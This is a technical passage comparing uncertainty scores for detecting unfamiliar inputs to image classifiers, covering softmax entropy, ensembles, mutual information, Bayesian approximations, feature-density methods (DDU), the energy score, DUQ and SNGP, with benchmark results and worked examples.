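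These results don't show how much pre-training contributed, because the network design and the image collections changed too. Satellite images and pets are also easy to tell apart. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika made a closer comparison in a 2019 experiment, which Pearce and colleagues cite. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, pre-training raised the AUROC of a softmax score from 91.8% to 95.7% on house numbers, and from 77.6% to 83.8% across various unfamiliar sets.

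Pre-training also makes "unfamiliar" harder to define. ImageNet contains many photographs of cats and dogs, so the network had already seen pets even when it was fine-tuned only on bean leaves. High entropy on a picture of a dog therefore shows that the dog does not fit the bean classes, not that the network had no data on dogs.

### The dispute over ambiguous data

Mukhoti and colleagues drew a more negative conclusion than Pearce and colleagues did in the same year. They argued that entropy does well on benchmarks because curated data sets contain few ambiguous images, so an image with high entropy is usually an unfamiliar one.

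Pearce and colleagues accept that entropy cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They respond that, by the same reasoning, entropy could not reveal aleatoric uncertainty either, since a high value might come from missing data. This is correct, but it does not help someone who needs to know why a particular image has high entropy.

Mukhoti and colleagues also accept that networks trained on the same data can give an unfamiliar image very different entropies. They predict only that entropy averaged over networks is higher for unfamiliar images. Their benchmark results are consistent with this. The softmax entropy of their CIFAR-10 networks averaged an AUROC of 89.4% for CIFAR-100, 88.4% for Tiny ImageNet and 94% for house numbers. The average is useful for comparing methods, but a hospital or factory usually runs one network, which may do worse than average.

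Their most practical reply is that people can check for ambiguity by looking at training and test accuracy. If two labels are equally likely for an image, even the best classifier gets it wrong half the time. A test accuracy of 99% therefore means that at most 2% of the test images can be this ambiguous, too few to have much effect on a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. An accuracy of 76% would allow up to 48%, although the errors could also come from a poorly trained network. The check also fails if the test set's creators removed unclear images that the system later receives in use.

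A test by Mukhoti and colleagues shows how much ambiguous images can reduce accuracy when entropy is used to select training data. They started with 20 labelled digits and used a score to select five more to label at a time. When the pool contained only ordinary digits, reaching 90% accuracy took 245 labelled digits with softmax entropy and 160 with feature density. They then used a pool of 1,000 ordinary and 60,000 ambiguous digits. Accuracy peaked at about 50% with entropy, while feature density reached 70% with 240 labelled digits. Ambiguous digits keep their high entropy however many of them are labelled, so selecting by entropy keeps adding more of them. Entropy also did worse on the ordinary digits, so the added ambiguity does not explain the whole difference.

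The two groups tested data with different amounts of ambiguity. Pearce and colleagues used data with little ambiguity and took their unfamiliar images from unrelated collections. They warn that softmax scores may be less effective on other kinds of unfamiliar data. Mukhoti and colleagues made half or more of their digits ambiguous, which is an extreme case. Most real data sets probably fall between the two, like ImageNet, where Li and colleagues found many photographs with objects from more than one class.

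### Near and far images in larger benchmarks

Later benchmarks use larger data sets and choose unfamiliar images more carefully. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides the unfamiliar sets into near and far. For classifiers trained on CIFAR, near sets show other kinds of objects, while far sets contain digits, textures or scenes. The researchers could not sort the ImageNet sets by content in the same way, so they called a set near if existing methods did poorly on it. Part of the gap between near and far ImageNet results therefore comes from this definition.

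They tested top-class probability rather than entropy. The two scores usually give similar results, although entropy was 0.7 points better on average in Pearce and colleagues' ResNet-18 tests and 2 points better for CIFAR-100. The AUROCs for top-class probability were:

| Training data | Network | Near sets (%) | Far sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
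| ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 85.2 |

For CIFAR-100, the far sets were harder to detect than the near ones, so images that look less like the training data do not necessarily get lower confidence. This is what we would expect if the score depends on the features that remain after filtering and not on distance from the training data.

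For the 1,000-class network, temperature scaling raised the AUROC to 77.1% on near sets and 87.6% on far sets, because with many classes it can change how images are ranked. The best alternative score that needed no retraining reached 78.2% and 95.7%, a much larger improvement on far sets than on near ones. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the class centres, reached only 55.4% and 74.3%, so the advantage of feature density on small images doesn't carry over to every feature-space score on ImageNet.

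More recent measurements for ImageNet classifiers are similar. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested top-class probability with a Swin-T transformer on the same near and far sets. The AUROC ranged from 71.8% on the hardest near set to 89.9% on the easiest far set, and averaged 76.8% on the near sets and 86.3% on the far sets. *DAVIS* (Hassan, 2026) reported average AUROCs between 80.7% and 82.7% for three convolutional networks on five unfamiliar sets.

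Pre-training on very large image collections can help. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested top-class probability with CLIP and DINOv2, two models pre-trained this way. The classifier that was more accurate on ImageNet also had the higher average AUROC over four unfamiliar sets, 87.3% compared with 82.0%. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier built on DINOv2 consistently did better than one with the same network design trained only on ImageNet. CLIP, used without further training, did better on far sets but had no clear advantage on near ones.

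The effect of network design is less clear. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, compared 484 ImageNet classifiers and found that vision transformers had the best softmax confidence for detecting errors and recognising unknown classes. They have since replaced this study with two papers from 2023. Zhang and colleagues found no general advantage for transformers, but they mainly compared more elaborate scores, many of them designed for convolutional networks.

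Zhang and colleagues also tested familiar objects that look different, by adding corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected pictures of the ImageNet classes to the familiar images. The AUROC of top-class probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near sets and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far sets. Classification accuracy on the familiar images also fell, from 76% to 54%. Lower confidence in a blurred dog is reasonable as a sign that the prediction might be wrong, but it causes a false alarm when confidence is used to judge whether the object belongs to a known class.

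The choice of unfamiliar images can lower the scores much further. Mukhoti and colleagues found that softmax entropy performed at about chance on ImageNet-O, whose images were selected because a ResNet-50 classified them confidently. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) selected images without relying on a classifier's confidence. They started with ImageNet validation images that an earlier review could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Human annotators examined each image with the help of reverse image searches and descriptions from a language model, and kept 655 images that they could confidently assign to a category outside the 1,000. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

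Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet with 21 scores, including top-class probability. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, every combination of classifier and score also accepted at least 51% of the unfamiliar ones. They also tested eight models that compare an image with the class names, without training on ImageNet. For these models, all seven scores tested, including entropy, accepted at least 87% of the unfamiliar images, compared with the 95% that a random score would accept.

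These images are unusually difficult because people had already mistaken them for ImageNet classes, and more than half show a close relative of the class on their original label. They may lie in regions with training data, because the ImageNet training images went through a similar labelling process and probably include similar pictures with the same wrong labels. Low entropy on such an image can mean the network learned the mistake from its training data.

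## What averaging several networks changes

In a region without training data, a single network's entropy reflects only one of many ways to extrapolate from the data. Training several networks can reveal others. A deep ensemble consists of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random initial weights, and it predicts the average of their class probabilities.

### Agreement near the data, disagreement elsewhere

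Where there are many training examples, the networks learn similar probabilities. In a region without training data, each network's output depends on its initial weights and the course of its training, so different networks may predict different classes. Averaging confident predictions of different classes gives an uncertain prediction.

Averaging the networks' predictions adds entropy only where the networks disagree, and the added entropy is the mutual information. The total also includes the networks' average entropy, so an ambiguous input still gets a high value.

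Bayesian neural networks produce a similar average in a different way. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible weights, and use Bayes' rule to shift probability towards weights that fit the training labels well, which gives the posterior. If two sets of weights have equal prior probability and fit the labels equally well, they are equally probable under the posterior, even if they extrapolate in opposite directions. Nobody can compute the average over the whole posterior of a large network exactly, so practitioners approximate it with a limited number of sampled networks or a simpler distribution. Monte Carlo dropout is one such approximation, and some researchers regard deep ensembles as another.

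Suppose an ensemble for the two Gaussian classes consists of five linear classifiers with logit differences 4x₁ + sx₂, where s is −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 or 0.4. Most of the data have x₂ between −2 and 2, where the sx₂ term changes the logit difference by at most 0.8, so all five classifiers fit the data almost equally well. All values in the table are in bits.

| Point | Entropy of the exact classifier | Predictive entropy of the ensemble | Mutual information |
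|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), between the classes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0), a class centre | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 |
| (0, 10), empty | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| (1, 10), empty | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| (10, 0), empty | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0 |

The ensemble raises the entropy at (1, 10) from 0.13 to 0.55 bits. Its mutual information also separates (0, 10) from (0, 0), which have the same entropy. But nothing changes at (10, 0), where all five members have a logit difference of 40.

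The five decision boundaries are lines through the origin with slightly different tilts, so they fan out above and below the data. The members disagree about the class only between the outermost lines, a region that covers about 6% of all directions. In the other 94%, they all become certain of the same class as the distance from the origin grows. Neural networks are more flexible and can disagree in more places, such as the gap in the one-dimensional experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues. But an ensemble in the same paper had high entropy only along the boundary between two half-moons.

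### Five certain members

ReLU networks become certain along almost every ray, so far from the data an ensemble's prediction amounts to a vote. Suppose that five members each give one of two classes a probability of practically 1. If three choose class A and two choose class B, the average probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the predictive entropy is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits

Each of the five members has zero entropy, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the averaged prediction. With two classes, both are 0.97 bits for a 3–2 vote, 0.72 bits for a 4–1 vote, and zero for a unanimous vote. No other values are possible at any distance from the data.

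How often all five members predict the same class depends on how similarly they extrapolate. If each independently predicted one of the two classes at random, all five would agree in one case out of 16. If each independently had a 90% chance of predicting class A, they would agree in 59% of cases. The members share a design and a training set, so there is little reason to expect their predictions to be independent.

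The number of members also limits the scores. The mutual information of M members cannot exceed log₂ M bits, which is 2.32 bits for five members. When all five are certain, the entropy of their averaged prediction equals the mutual information. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, it therefore stays below a quarter of the 9.97-bit maximum, even if each member predicts a different class.

### Scores that stop changing with distance

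Ulmer and Cinà prove a general limit of this kind in their Theorem 1, which covers ensembles and approximate Bayesian methods that average a finite number of ReLU networks. The theorem considers an input with one feature that grows without bound while the others stay fixed. Each network divides the input space differently, so the input ends up in a different final region for each. The theorem assumes that the matrix V, which maps inputs to logits, has no zero entries in any network's final region. As the feature grows, the top-class probability, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the predictive entropy and the mutual information then approach fixed values.

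The fixed value can be high. If the entries in the growing feature's column of V also all differ, as Proposition 2 requires, each network's probability for one class approaches 1, and the limit depends only on how many networks favor each class. The entropy can then stay near 0.97 bits, or near zero, however far the input moves. The theorem rules out a score that keeps rising with distance, which Ulmer and Cinà would expect of a reliable detector.

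The scores converge even without the assumption about zeros. Once a network reaches its final region, every logit changes linearly as the feature grows. The classes whose logits rise fastest eventually share all the probability in fixed proportions. Each network's probabilities therefore converge, and so does any continuous score calculated from them.

Ulmer and Cinà also mapped the uncertainty of several methods on the half-moons data. Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble both had large open regions of constant uncertainty. These regions were less apparent for an anchored ensemble, whose training procedure encourages the members to differ. When uncertainty was measured by mutual information, it was lowest around the training data, as it should be. Ulmer and Cinà suggest that dropout did worse because it tends to produce variations on a single solution, while separately trained networks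 often reach different ones.

### Uncertain weights in one network

A Gaussian distribution over the weights can keep a ReLU classifier from becoming completely certain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove this for two classes, using a standard approximation for the average probability. In the simplest version, only the last layer is uncertain. Its weight vector has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and φ is the feature vector of the input. The logit difference then has mean μ·φ and variance φᵀΣφ, and the average probability is approximately 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where

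z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Far along a ray, φ grows in proportion to distance, so the mean logit difference does too. Its variance grows with the square of the distance, which makes the denominator grow in proportion to distance as well. The ratio therefore levels off. Theorem 2.4 bounds its limit by

|z| ≤ ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ)

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance of the weights in the direction where they are least uncertain. Theorem 2.3 gives a similar bound when all layers are uncertain.

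The bound keeps the confidence below 1, but the confidence may still be very close to 1. Suppose the Gaussian example uses the coordinates as features, with a mean weight vector of (4, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 for each weight. The formula gives an entropy of 0.058 bits at the class centre (2, 0) and 0.019 bits at (10, 0), with a limit of 0.018 bits further out. The classifier is still more certain in the empty region than at the class centre. Raising the standard deviation to 4 raises the limit to 0.65 bits, but it also raises the entropy at the class centre to 0.66 bits.

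The formula also overstates the uncertainty in this case. Far to the right, each classifier drawn from the distribution gives a probability near 0 or 1, so the exact average probability is the share of draws with a positive first weight. With a standard deviation of 1, this share is 99.997%, while the formula gives 99.8%. Five sampled classifiers would almost always predict the same class, and their average prediction would have almost zero entropy.

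Kristiadi and colleagues also analyse the Laplace approximation, which builds the Gaussian around the weights of an already trained network. It gives more variance to weights that can change without much effect on the training loss. The network needs no retraining, and the formula above leaves its decision boundary unchanged. Proposition 2.5 shows that confidence falls as the prior variance increases. A small prior variance restores the ordinary network's confidence, while a large one makes the network underconfident on familiar inputs, so the user still has to choose the value.

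On a two-dimensional data set, the last-layer and all-layer versions were both confident near the training points and uncertain elsewhere. For more than two classes, Kristiadi and colleagues support their claim only with experiments. A last-layer method also cannot undo feature collapse, because inputs with the same features get the same mean, variance and entropy.

The limit on uncertainty disappears if the variance grows faster than the square of the distance. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) add infinitely many ReLU features to a finite Bayesian network, using a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The denominator in the formula for z then grows faster than the numerator, so z approaches zero and the two classes become equally probable. They report that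 the extension takes little computation to add to a trained Bayesian network and does not affect its predictions near the data.

### Choosing which digits to label

In active learning, a system repeatedly selects unlabelled examples for a person to label, then retrains on the larger set. New labels help most where the model lacks data, and much less where the label is inherently ambiguous. Active learning is therefore a good test of whether an uncertainty score distinguishes missing data from ambiguous labels.

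Mukhoti and colleagues also tested an ensemble of three networks in their experiment on choosing digits to label. The experiment began with 20 labelled digits and added five at a time until there were 300. After each step, they trained the network for 100 passes through the labelled data and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. One pool of images to choose from contained only ordinary digits, and the other had 60 ambiguous images for every ordinary one.

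| Score | Labels needed for 90% accuracy, ordinary pool | Result with the mostly ambiguous pool |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy of one network | 245 | Accuracy peaked at about 50% |
| Predictive entropy of the ensemble | 185 | Worse than feature density, by a growing margin |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 155 | Among the two best scores |
| Feature density of one network | 160 | 70% accuracy with 240 labels |

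Averaging alone saved 60 labels on the ordinary pool, and switching from predictive entropy to mutual information saved another 30. The choice of score mattered more when most of the pool was ambiguous. As the networks learn that an image could be either a 4 or a 9, they all give the two digits equal probability, so their mutual information for similar images falls towards zero while their predictive entropy stays near 1 bit.

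A random sample of 280 images from the mostly ambiguous pool would contain only four or five ordinary digits, so a useful score has to be very selective. Mutual information took more computation than feature density because the ensemble required three training runs instead of one after every five labels.

### Why clean benchmarks hide the difference

On standard image benchmarks, predictive entropy often does as well as mutual information. Mukhoti and colleagues compared the two using ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR images and ensembles of three networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

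| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax entropy, one network | Predictive entropy, ensemble | Mutual information, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.4 | 97.7 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.4 | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 88.4 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 81.5 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 50.7 | 51.2 | 55.5 |

Predictive entropy includes the average entropy of the individual members. This does little harm in these collections, because few of the familiar images are ambiguous. It can even help, because the members are often uncertain about unfamiliar images too.

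As a made-up example, suppose a clear, familiar image has mutual information of 0.01 bits and an average member entropy of 0.05 bits, while an unfamiliar image has 0.3 and 0.4 bits. Predictive entropy is the sum of the two, so it is 0.06 bits for the familiar image and 0.7 bits for the unfamiliar one. Both predictive entropy and mutual information therefore rank the unfamiliar image as more uncertain. If the familiar image is ambiguous instead, with the same mutual information but an average member entropy of 0.95 bits, its predictive entropy rises to 0.96 bits. Predictive entropy then ranks the familiar image as more uncertain, while mutual information still ranks the unfamiliar one higher.

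On ImageNet-O, mutual information had an AUROC 4 to 6 points higher than predictive entropy for three different network designs. One reason may be that many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes. Another may be that ImageNet-O was built from images that a single network classified confidently. When each member has low entropy, disagreement between members is the main remaining sign that an image is unfamiliar. Even so, the best AUROC for mutual information was only 58%.

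### Recent comparisons of second-order methods

Mutual information is only one way to measure disagreement. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, derive a family of measures from different loss functions. With the log loss, epistemic uncertainty equals mutual information. With the zero-one loss, which counts only whether the predicted class is right, it equals the average difference between the probability each member gives its own top class and the probability it gives the ensemble's top class. If there are two classes and two members give class A probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99, the zero-one measure is zero because both choose A, while the mutual information is 0.24 bits.

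In their experiments, mutual information was best for OOD detection, but the zero-one measure consistently did better in active learning. For selective prediction, the best measure was total uncertainty derived from the loss used to count the errors. So mutual information's advantage over entropy on Dirty-MNIST does not mean it is better than every other measure of disagreement.

A credal set replaces the average with a set of plausible probability distributions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, build one from an ensemble by taking the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class. One measure of epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. If five members are each certain but split 3–2 between classes A and B, the probability of class A ranges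 from 0 to 1 and the difference is 1 bit. A 4–1 split gives the same range and difference, whereas mutual information falls from 0.97 to 0.72 bits. A unanimous vote gives zero with either method, so credal sets do not help where all members extrapolate the same way.

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same predictions, using six kinds of model, 14 benchmarks and three measures for each approach. Neither approach was consistently better, and the results depended heavily on the measure. The differences were clearer in out-of-distribution detection than in selective prediction.

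In a broader benchmark included in the software package *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet and averaged results over three runs. When they used total uncertainty to decide which predictions to withhold, a single network was highly competitive with the more elaborate methods. For recognising textures and photographs of plants and animals as unfamiliar, they used epistemic uncertainty, and deep ensembles and a credal method called CreRL clearly beat the single network. Evidential methods, which train one network to output a distribution over class probabilities, were among the worst at both tasks. Predicting a second-order distribution is evidently not enough if nothing makes it wide where data are missing.

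Ensembles whose members share most of their parameters can also produce useful disagreement. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026) start from one pre-trained network and factor each weight matrix into fixed directions and a list of numbers that scale them. Each member learns its own scaling numbers, biases and output layer, and all members share the directions. For typical transformers, this adds about 1% or less to the number of parameters, excluding the small output layers, but every member still has to process each input.

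With networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the singular value ensemble's average mutual information was 3.4 times as high on CIFAR-10 images as on familiar ones, compared with 3.2 times for a conventional deep ensemble. The singular value ensemble had much lower mutual information in absolute terms, so a threshold chosen for one kind of ensemble would not suit the other. The ratio compares only averages and does not show how much the two distributions overlap. For detection, Turkoglu and colleagues used top-class probability instead, which gave an AUROC of 81.6% for the singular value ensemble, 79.2% for the deep ensemble and 76.6% for a single network.

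### A model that returns to equal probabilities

TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, behaves differently far from its examples. It was trained on a very large number of synthetic data sets. To classify a new input, it takes a labelled data set as context and outputs class probabilities in a single pass, without further training. These probabilities approximate a Bayesian average over the processes that could have generated the data, but the model does not output the individual predictions behind the average.

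Fortini, Petrone and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference*, estimate the epistemic part from how the prediction changes as the context grows. For a fixed input, let Δₖ be the change in the predicted probability when the model receives its k-th labelled example. After n examples, their estimate of the epistemic variance is

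(1/n²) Σₖ k² Δₖ²

The variance is high for a prediction that still changes noticeably after many examples and low for one that has settled. This variance is used to divide the predictive entropy into an epistemic and an aleatoric part.

On two half-moons and on three interlocking spirals, TabPFN gave all classes about equal probability far from the data, so its predictive entropy there was close to the maximum. The estimated epistemic uncertainty was low, so most of this entropy counted as ambiguity between the classes. By contrast, the members of an ensemble of ReLU networks each tend to become certain far from the data, so any remaining predictive entropy comes from disagreement between them and counts as epistemic.

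How much of the predictive entropy at the empty point is mutual information depends on what each plausible model predicts there. Suppose the average probability of a class is 0.5, which gives 1 bit of predictive entropy. If half the models predict 0 and half predict 1, all of it is mutual information. If their predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 0.28 bits are. If they all predict 0.5, none of it is. If the probability stays at 0.5 as examples arrive elsewhere, every Δₖ is zero, and the estimate is the same as for a coin known to be fair. But labels collected at the empty point itself might still change the prediction a great deal.

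The reversal did not occur in every test. In a logistic-regression example, epistemic uncertainty was highest for inputs outside the range of the data, and aleatoric uncertainty peaked near the decision boundary. Fortini and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether TabPFN meets the conditions of their theorem and that they had to assume the rate at which its predictions settle. The low epistemic values may therefore partly reflect the estimator rather than the model.

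They suggest that low epistemic uncertainty far from the data could be useful when a search should stay close to known examples, such as a search for stable molecules. It would be a fault in a monitor meant to catch unfamiliar inputs. On the half-moons and spirals, a threshold on epistemic uncertainty would accept distant inputs that a threshold on predictive entropy would flag. The same could happen with an ordinary ensemble if its members' predictions all approach equal probabilities on unfamiliar inputs, because their agreement would make epistemic uncertainty low.

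## Scores and training methods that respond to missing data

To detect inputs unlike the training data, an engineer can add a separate score for familiarity and leave the classifier's probabilities unchanged, or change the classifier or its training so that its entropy rises away from the data. With the second approach, high entropy can mean that an input is either unfamiliar or ambiguous. A separate score can distinguish the two.

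### Density for familiarity, entropy for ambiguity

The method that Mukhoti and colleagues call Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) uses two scores from one network:

1. Train a network with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Use the usual cross-entropy loss together with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch the differences between its inputs.
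2. Run the training set through the finished network once and record every feature vector.
3. For each class k, compute the mean μₖ and covariance matrix Σₖ of its feature vectors, and its share πₖ of the training set.
4. For a new input with features h, compute the softmax entropy and the feature density

q(h) = Σₖ πₖ N(h; μₖ, Σₖ)

where N is the Gaussian density. If q(h) is low, the input is unfamiliar and its entropy means little. If q(h) is high, the entropy shows whether the input is ambiguous. In the Gaussian example, with the coordinates as features, the density is negligible at both (10, 0) and (0, 10), so DDU flags both points although one has almost no entropy and the other has 1 bit. At (0, 0) the density is 0.022 and the entropy is 1 bit, which marks the point as familiar but ambiguous.

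Feature density also responds to the amount of training data, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should. When Mukhoti and colleagues increased the training set from 1% to 10% of Dirty-MNIST, the density rose while the softmax entropy stayed roughly the same.

The method needs no unfamiliar examples, and computing its density takes far less work than training several networks. But the covariances can be difficult to estimate. For example, ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, so a single class's covariance matrix has no inverse unless the engineer regularises it.

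### Keeping different inputs apart

A density in feature space fails under feature collapse, because unfamiliar inputs then have familiar features. DDU tries to prevent this with a bi-Lipschitz condition, which requires that for any two inputs x and x′

K_L ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ K_U ‖x − x′‖

for two positive constants K_L and K_U. The lower bound keeps distant inputs from landing on the same features. The upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, which could harm accuracy on new data.

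Residual connections and spectral normalisation together enforce the two bounds. A residual block computes x + g(x). If g stretches distances by a factor of at most c, with c below 1, the triangle inequality implies that the block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. Without the added x, the block could map two different inputs to the same point and still satisfy the limit on stretching.

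This guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to a thousandth or increase it 58-fold. The lower bound also cannot hold for all images if the network has fewer features than the image has pixel values, because any continuous function from a region to a space with fewer dimensions gives some different inputs the same output. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, while a Wide-ResNet-28-10, one of the networks that Mukhoti and colleagues used, has 640 final features. Spectral normalisation therefore makes collapse less likely but cannot exclude it. The condition also preserves distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are, since shifting a picture slightly can change most of its pixels.

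### Why the density needs its own model

A mixture with one Gaussian per class provides class probabilities as well as a density, so the softmax layer may seem unnecessary. But the log-likelihood of a labelled feature vector has two parts:

log q(h, y) = log q(y|h) + log q(h)

Good class probabilities require a high first term on average, and a good density requires a high second term. Fitting each Gaussian to its own class maximises the sum of the two terms, but does not necessarily maximise either one. Mukhoti and colleagues state this as Proposition 5.3.

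The Gaussian example with 10% of its labels flipped shows the conflict. Along the first coordinate, the only one that matters here, the inputs still form two clouds with unit variance around −2 and 2, so a mixture of exactly these clouds gives the best density. But if each cloud represents one class, this mixture gives an entropy of 0.004 bits at x₁ = 2, where the correct value is 0.47 bits.

Fitting one Gaussian to the examples of each label does not solve the problem. Each label now has a tenth of its examples in the wrong cloud, so the fitted means move in to −1.6 and 1.6 and the variances grow to 2.44. The entropy at x₁ = 2 is then 0.36 bits, which is closer to the true value but still too low. The fitted density is 0.151 midway between the clouds and 0.133 at their centres, so points in the sparse middle score as more familiar than points at either centre. The true densities are 0.054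 and 0.200.

DDU takes class probabilities from the softmax layer instead of from this mixture. An engineer can apply temperature scaling to the softmax without changing the density. The density may still be inaccurate, as it is in this example, if the features of a class do not form a single Gaussian cloud.

### Results on small images and ImageNet-O

Mukhoti and colleagues compared DDU with other scores on networks trained on CIFAR images. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over 25 runs. DUQ and SNGP are classifiers whose output layers respond to distance.

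| Method | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 | 81.5 |
| Energy score | 94.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 81.3 |
| DUQ | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 | did not converge |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 | 78.9 |
| DDU feature density | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 83.1 |
| Predictive entropy, five networks | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 83.0 |

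Feature density outperformed softmax entropy by 1.6 to 3.4 points and roughly matched the ensemble. The gains over entropy were modest because entropy already works well on clean datasets like these. DDU's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.97%, compared with 95.98% for ordinary training.

On ImageNet-O, whose images earlier researchers had selected because a ResNet-50 classified them confidently, the differences are larger:

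| Network | Softmax entropy | Energy score | DDU feature density | Mutual information, three networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.65 | 53.88 | 59.44 | 55.46 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 50.44 | 54.92 | 63.15 | 57.98 |
| VGG-16 | 50.51 | 51.15 | 51.73 | 56.56 |

This comparison favours density because the images were chosen for high softmax confidence, which removes those that entropy would detect but does not directly remove those with unusual features. The chance-level results for entropy therefore do not show how often it fails on unfamiliar photographs in general. Even so, density reached only 59% with ResNet-50, so many of these images also have features that look familiar.

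Feature density performed barely better than chance with VGG-16, which has no residual connections. This fits the feature collapse explanation, although the lack of residual connections is not the only difference between VGG-16 and the other networks.

### The energy score

The energy score, which dates from 2020, needs neither retraining nor a fitted density. It uses the logarithm of the softmax denominator,

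s(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where a low value suggests an unfamiliar input. Unlike entropy, it depends on the size of the logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give 4.17, while 14, 12 and 11 give 14.17, although the probabilities are the same.

The training loss does not determine this size. Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, but it can change the energy score completely. With logits 2x₁ and −2x₁, the Gaussian classifier has a score of 4 at the class centre (2, 0) and 20 at (10, 0), so the empty point is scored as more familiar than the class centre. If we add −½(x₁² + x₂²) − 2 − log 4π to both logits, the energy score becomes the exact log density of the data, which is very low at (10, 0).

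The energy score can still help with images whose features are weak, because all their logits may be small. In the CIFAR tests it was about as good as entropy, and on ImageNet-O it was 0.6 to 4.5 points better. But it is computed from the original network's features and logits, so it cannot reverse feature collapse.

### Output layers that measure distance

DUQ replaces the softmax with a radial basis function layer, which compares an input's features with one centroid per class. The match with a centroid at distance r is

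exp(−r² / 2s²)

where s is a fixed length scale. An input far from every centroid matches no class, so it gets high uncertainty even if one centroid is much closer than the others. This is the behaviour that a linear softmax layer lacks.

Mukhoti and colleagues point out that DUQ's score does not separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. An ambiguous input can lie between two centroids and match neither. If the centroids are at the two class centres of the Gaussian example and s = 1, the closest match is 0.14 both at (0, 0), where the classes tie, and at (4, 0), where the right-hand class is practically certain. DUQ also needs a penalty on the network's gradients during training and has extra settings to tune. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.6%, 1.4 points below the ordinary network's.

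SNGP combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process output layer, which gives each logit a mean and a variance. With a distance-based kernel, the variance grows away from the training features while the mean returns towards zero, so the class probabilities become more equal. In the Bayesian last layer of Kristiadi and colleagues, by contrast, the mean logit difference keeps growing with distance and can offset much of the effect of the added variance.

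The SNGP paper justifies equal probabilities for unfamiliar inputs as the prediction that minimizes the worst-case log loss. If nothing is known about the label, any class might be correct, so the largest possible loss is −log of the smallest class probability. This is lowest when all K probabilities are 1/K. With ten classes, equal probabilities give a loss of 2.30 nats whatever the label. A prediction that gives one class 99% and divides the rest evenly has a loss of 0.01 nats if that class is correct, but 6.80 nats otherwise.

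This leads to a target that mixes two predictions,

p(k|x) = a(x) p_in(k|x) + (1 − a(x)) / K

where a(x) is the probability that the input is familiar and p_in contains the correct class probabilities for familiar inputs. The argument shows what to predict if a(x) is known, but the network still has to estimate familiarity from its features. It also guards against the worst label rather than a likely one. Where a pattern continues beyond the data, a classifier that extrapolates will have a lower loss than one that returns to equal probabilities.

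The entropy of this mixture is high both for ambiguous familiar inputs and for unfamiliar ones. Separating them would require comparing samples of the logits. According to Mukhoti and colleagues, this requires modeling how the logits of different classes vary together, which SNGP does not do. In their active-learning test on mostly ambiguous digits, DUQ and SNGP did significantly worse than DDU and the ensemble's mutual information.

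### Training on unfamiliar examples

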